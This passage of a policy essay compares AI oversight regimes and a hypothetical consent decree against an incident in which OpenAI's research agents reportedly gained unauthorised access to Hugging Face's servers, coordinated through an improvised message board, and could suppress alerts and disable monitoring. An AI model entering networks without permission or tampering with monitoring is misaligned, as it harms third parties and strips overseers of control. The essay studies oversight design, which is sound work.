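4. If a model enters a computer or network without permission or tampers with monitoring, the developer may not continue the test until it has fixed the cause and the committee agrees that it is safe to resume. The committee may also pause any other covered test for up to 14 days if it finds a serious danger. Only the judge can extend that pause.
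5. The developer may challenge a pause before the judge at once. The pause stays in force during the challenge and any appeal, unless a court orders otherwise.
6. Either side may propose changes to the technical terms. An agreed change takes effect ten days after the parties file it, unless the judge objects. If they disagree, the committee gives its advice within two weeks and the judge aims to rule within 30 days. A new kind of model or a better safety test is a sufficient reason to ask for a change.
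7. The decree lasts five years. A year before it expires, the developer must show that it has complied. If it cannot, the decree continues until it can.

The reporting duty depends on what a model did, so it applies even if nobody was hurt. It starts when any employee notices the problem, so early signs like those at OpenAI in May would reach the committee. The protected copies matter because models can interfere with records. According to Boone, California's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

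Clause 4 gives the committee much more power than Google's committee, which can only investigate and report. A developer can agree to this in a settlement, but a judge who gave outsiders the same power after a trial would probably face an appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends a court order that requires action but not one that only forbids something, so the clause forbids the developer to continue the test. The state's legislature addressed this problem for whistleblowers in SB 53, which keeps court orders protecting them in force while a company appeals.

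The fast route to modification is weak because the parties cannot force a judge to meet a deadline. If the judge is late, the old terms continue. That is tolerable when a developer wants looser rules but could be dangerous when the committee finds a new risk that the old terms do not cover. The committee's power to pause a test for 14 days would give the judge some time to rule on an urgent change.

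These terms would also delay the developer's testing considerably. If 80 of the incidents that California alleges had each stopped one test for three days, OpenAI would have lost 240 days of testing in total, though many tests run at the same time. Some of those incidents may have been trivial. After a few months, the parties could use clause 6 to exempt types of incident that had turned out to be harmless. Starting with broad terms and narrowing them is safer than the reverse, because the developer will always have a reason to ask for narrower terms.

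### The Hugging Face incident under each regime

The comparison below assumes that every regime was in force and staffed in May 2026. In fact, the Accord came later, the two federal proposals are not law, and the decree is hypothetical. The European entries treat the Commission's enforcement powers as already in effect, despite their August start date. Entries marked "inferred" are judgments about what would probably have happened. The others follow from the terms of each regime or from what officials did.

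The inferred dates come from OpenAI's own account. A team saw the first signs in late May. Assuming it saw them by 31 May, the decree would have required a report by 1 June, 39 days before agents found login details for Hugging Face on 10 July. If the team had failed to report, the security alert on 27 June would have meant that the decree required a report by 28 June, 12 days before the agents found the login details.

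Even if the incident behind the June alert had qualified for reporting under SB 53, the 15-day deadline would not have fallen until 12 July. By then, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had been running their own code on Hugging Face's servers for a day. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

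| Regime | Who would have known, and when | Who could have ordered a halt | Delay an appeal could add | Were rivals bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No state official, because the incident did not qualify. If it had, the Office of Emergency Services by 12 July or 4 August (inferred) | Nobody under this law | None, because there is no order to appeal | Yes, above the computing threshold |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office by about 25 July, if the duty covered these models (inferred) | The Commission for a model on the market, but probably not for an internal test (inferred) | A court challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision | Yes, if they offer large models in Europe |
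| White House Accord | The company's outside auditor, perhaps at the next audit (inferred) | Only the company itself (inferred) | None, because there is no order to appeal (inferred) | Only the other signatories, by promise |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal examiners, by about 28 June and possibly in late May (inferred) | Senior federal officials, if the evidence of severe harm was strong enough (inferred) | Little at first, because the halt continues while a court considers an extension, up to a fixed limit (inferred) | Yes, above the computing and spending thresholds |
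| Amodei's proposal | Evaluators inside the company, possibly in late May (inferred) | The government, at least for risky training (inferred) | Depends on the law that Congress passes (inferred) | Yes, other frontier developers |
| Hypothetical decree | The committee and the attorney general, by 1 June or 28 June (inferred) | The committee or the judge, and clause 4 forbids continuing in any case (inferred) | None, unless a court suspends the pause (inferred) | No |

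The European entry is especially uncertain. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so the Act may not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did develop for release, played a smaller part. The 25 July date is calculated as five days from when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face.

An emergency halt under ARI's blueprint might also have been harder to get than the table suggests. To extend the halt beyond 72 hours, the government would have to show a court substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. On 28 June it could have pointed to agents moving through OpenAI's network via an improvised message board, but a cautious judge might have called that a problem inside one company. The blueprint partly addresses this through its ordinary rules, which would probably have done more in June than the emergency power. They require developers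 to write conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, and they call for a halt whenever the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute.

Every regime depends on somebody recognising what the evidence means. The OpenAI staff who investigated the June alert had full access and still let the test continue. Outside evaluators with the same access might have made the same mistake. They would have had less reason to keep the test running, but they would also have had to find a few strange messages in an enormous volume of logs. The risk of such a mistake is the best argument for the automatic stop in clause 4, which applies even if the people on duty think the problem is minor. However, the stop works only if somebody records that a model has entered a network without permission.

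The decree does well in this comparison mainly because of its terms. It counts a near miss as an incident, requires a report within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and stops the test automatically. A legislature could put all three into a statute. The advantages of using a decree rather than a statute are smaller. A state can obtain a decree under existing law, the terms can name a particular company's systems, and the parties can change the technical terms in ten days if they agree. The judge can also punish disobedience as contempt, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty that would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size.

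Timing is the decree's greatest weakness. Nobody had sued OpenAI over its testing by May 2026, so no decree could have covered it. California did not sue until four months after the attack. A decree might prevent another incident at the same company but would rarely prevent the first. A decree against OpenAI would also not have required Anthropic or Meta to report the attacks by their own models.

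### Combining statutes and decrees

A statute and a decree can make up for each other's main weaknesses. The statute would require every frontier developer to secure its test environments, protect its logs, and report near misses within a day or two. A developer that broke these rules would come under a decree with stricter terms, including a technical committee and outside control over dangerous tests. Careful companies would avoid the cost of a committee, and the prospect of five years of close supervision would deter violations better than a fine of $1 million.

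California may already be able to do some of this. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and the state's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek court orders against unlawful business practices. A developer that ignored its own published safety framework might therefore face a penalty under SB 53 and an order to change its conduct. This is an inference from the two laws, and a developer could argue that the legislature meant the penalty to be the only consequence. Lawmakers could settle the point by stating that a court may order changes in conduct and appoint a technical committee.

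Reserving decrees for proven offenders is difficult because companies usually settle before anyone proves wrongdoing. If the stricter terms required a finding of guilt, a developer could escape them by paying a settlement. But if an accusation were enough, an attorney general could use weak cases to put disfavoured companies under supervision. A reasonable compromise would let a court enter the stricter terms after a judge's finding or a settlement in which the developer agreed to a written statement of the facts. OpenAI's published reports would supply much of that statement.

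If a federal agency supervised AI developers, courts would use decrees for the few cases in which a company resisted or repeatedly broke the rules. The agency's examiners could carry out routine inspections at every developer, which a court cannot do. They could also find the violations that justify a decree, so a state would not have to learn about an attack from the company's own announcement. ARI's emergency order divides the work in a similar way, since officials can act within hours but need a judge to continue for more than three days. The blueprint would leave states free to set stricter rules and would give developers no immunity for complying with federal ones, so state decrees could continue alongside it.

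Two supervisors could easily interfere with each other's work. A developer might receive different instructions from a federal examiner and a state court's committee, or tell each of them that the other had approved a test. It would also have to prepare similar reports twice. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A decree could include the same provision, and could let its reporting terms end once a law imposed equal or stricter ones on all developers. That would give a company under a decree a reason to support such a law. If the two supervisors disagreed about whether a test was safe, the test should stay paused until they or a judge resolved the disagreement.

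The White House Accord could also lead to consent decrees, even if it stays voluntary. A state could sue a company for deception if the company publicly promised audits and did not carry them out. A settlement could turn the promise into a court order and require the auditor to report to the technical committee as well as to the company. But companies could respond by promising less, whereas a statute's duties apply regardless of what they have promised.
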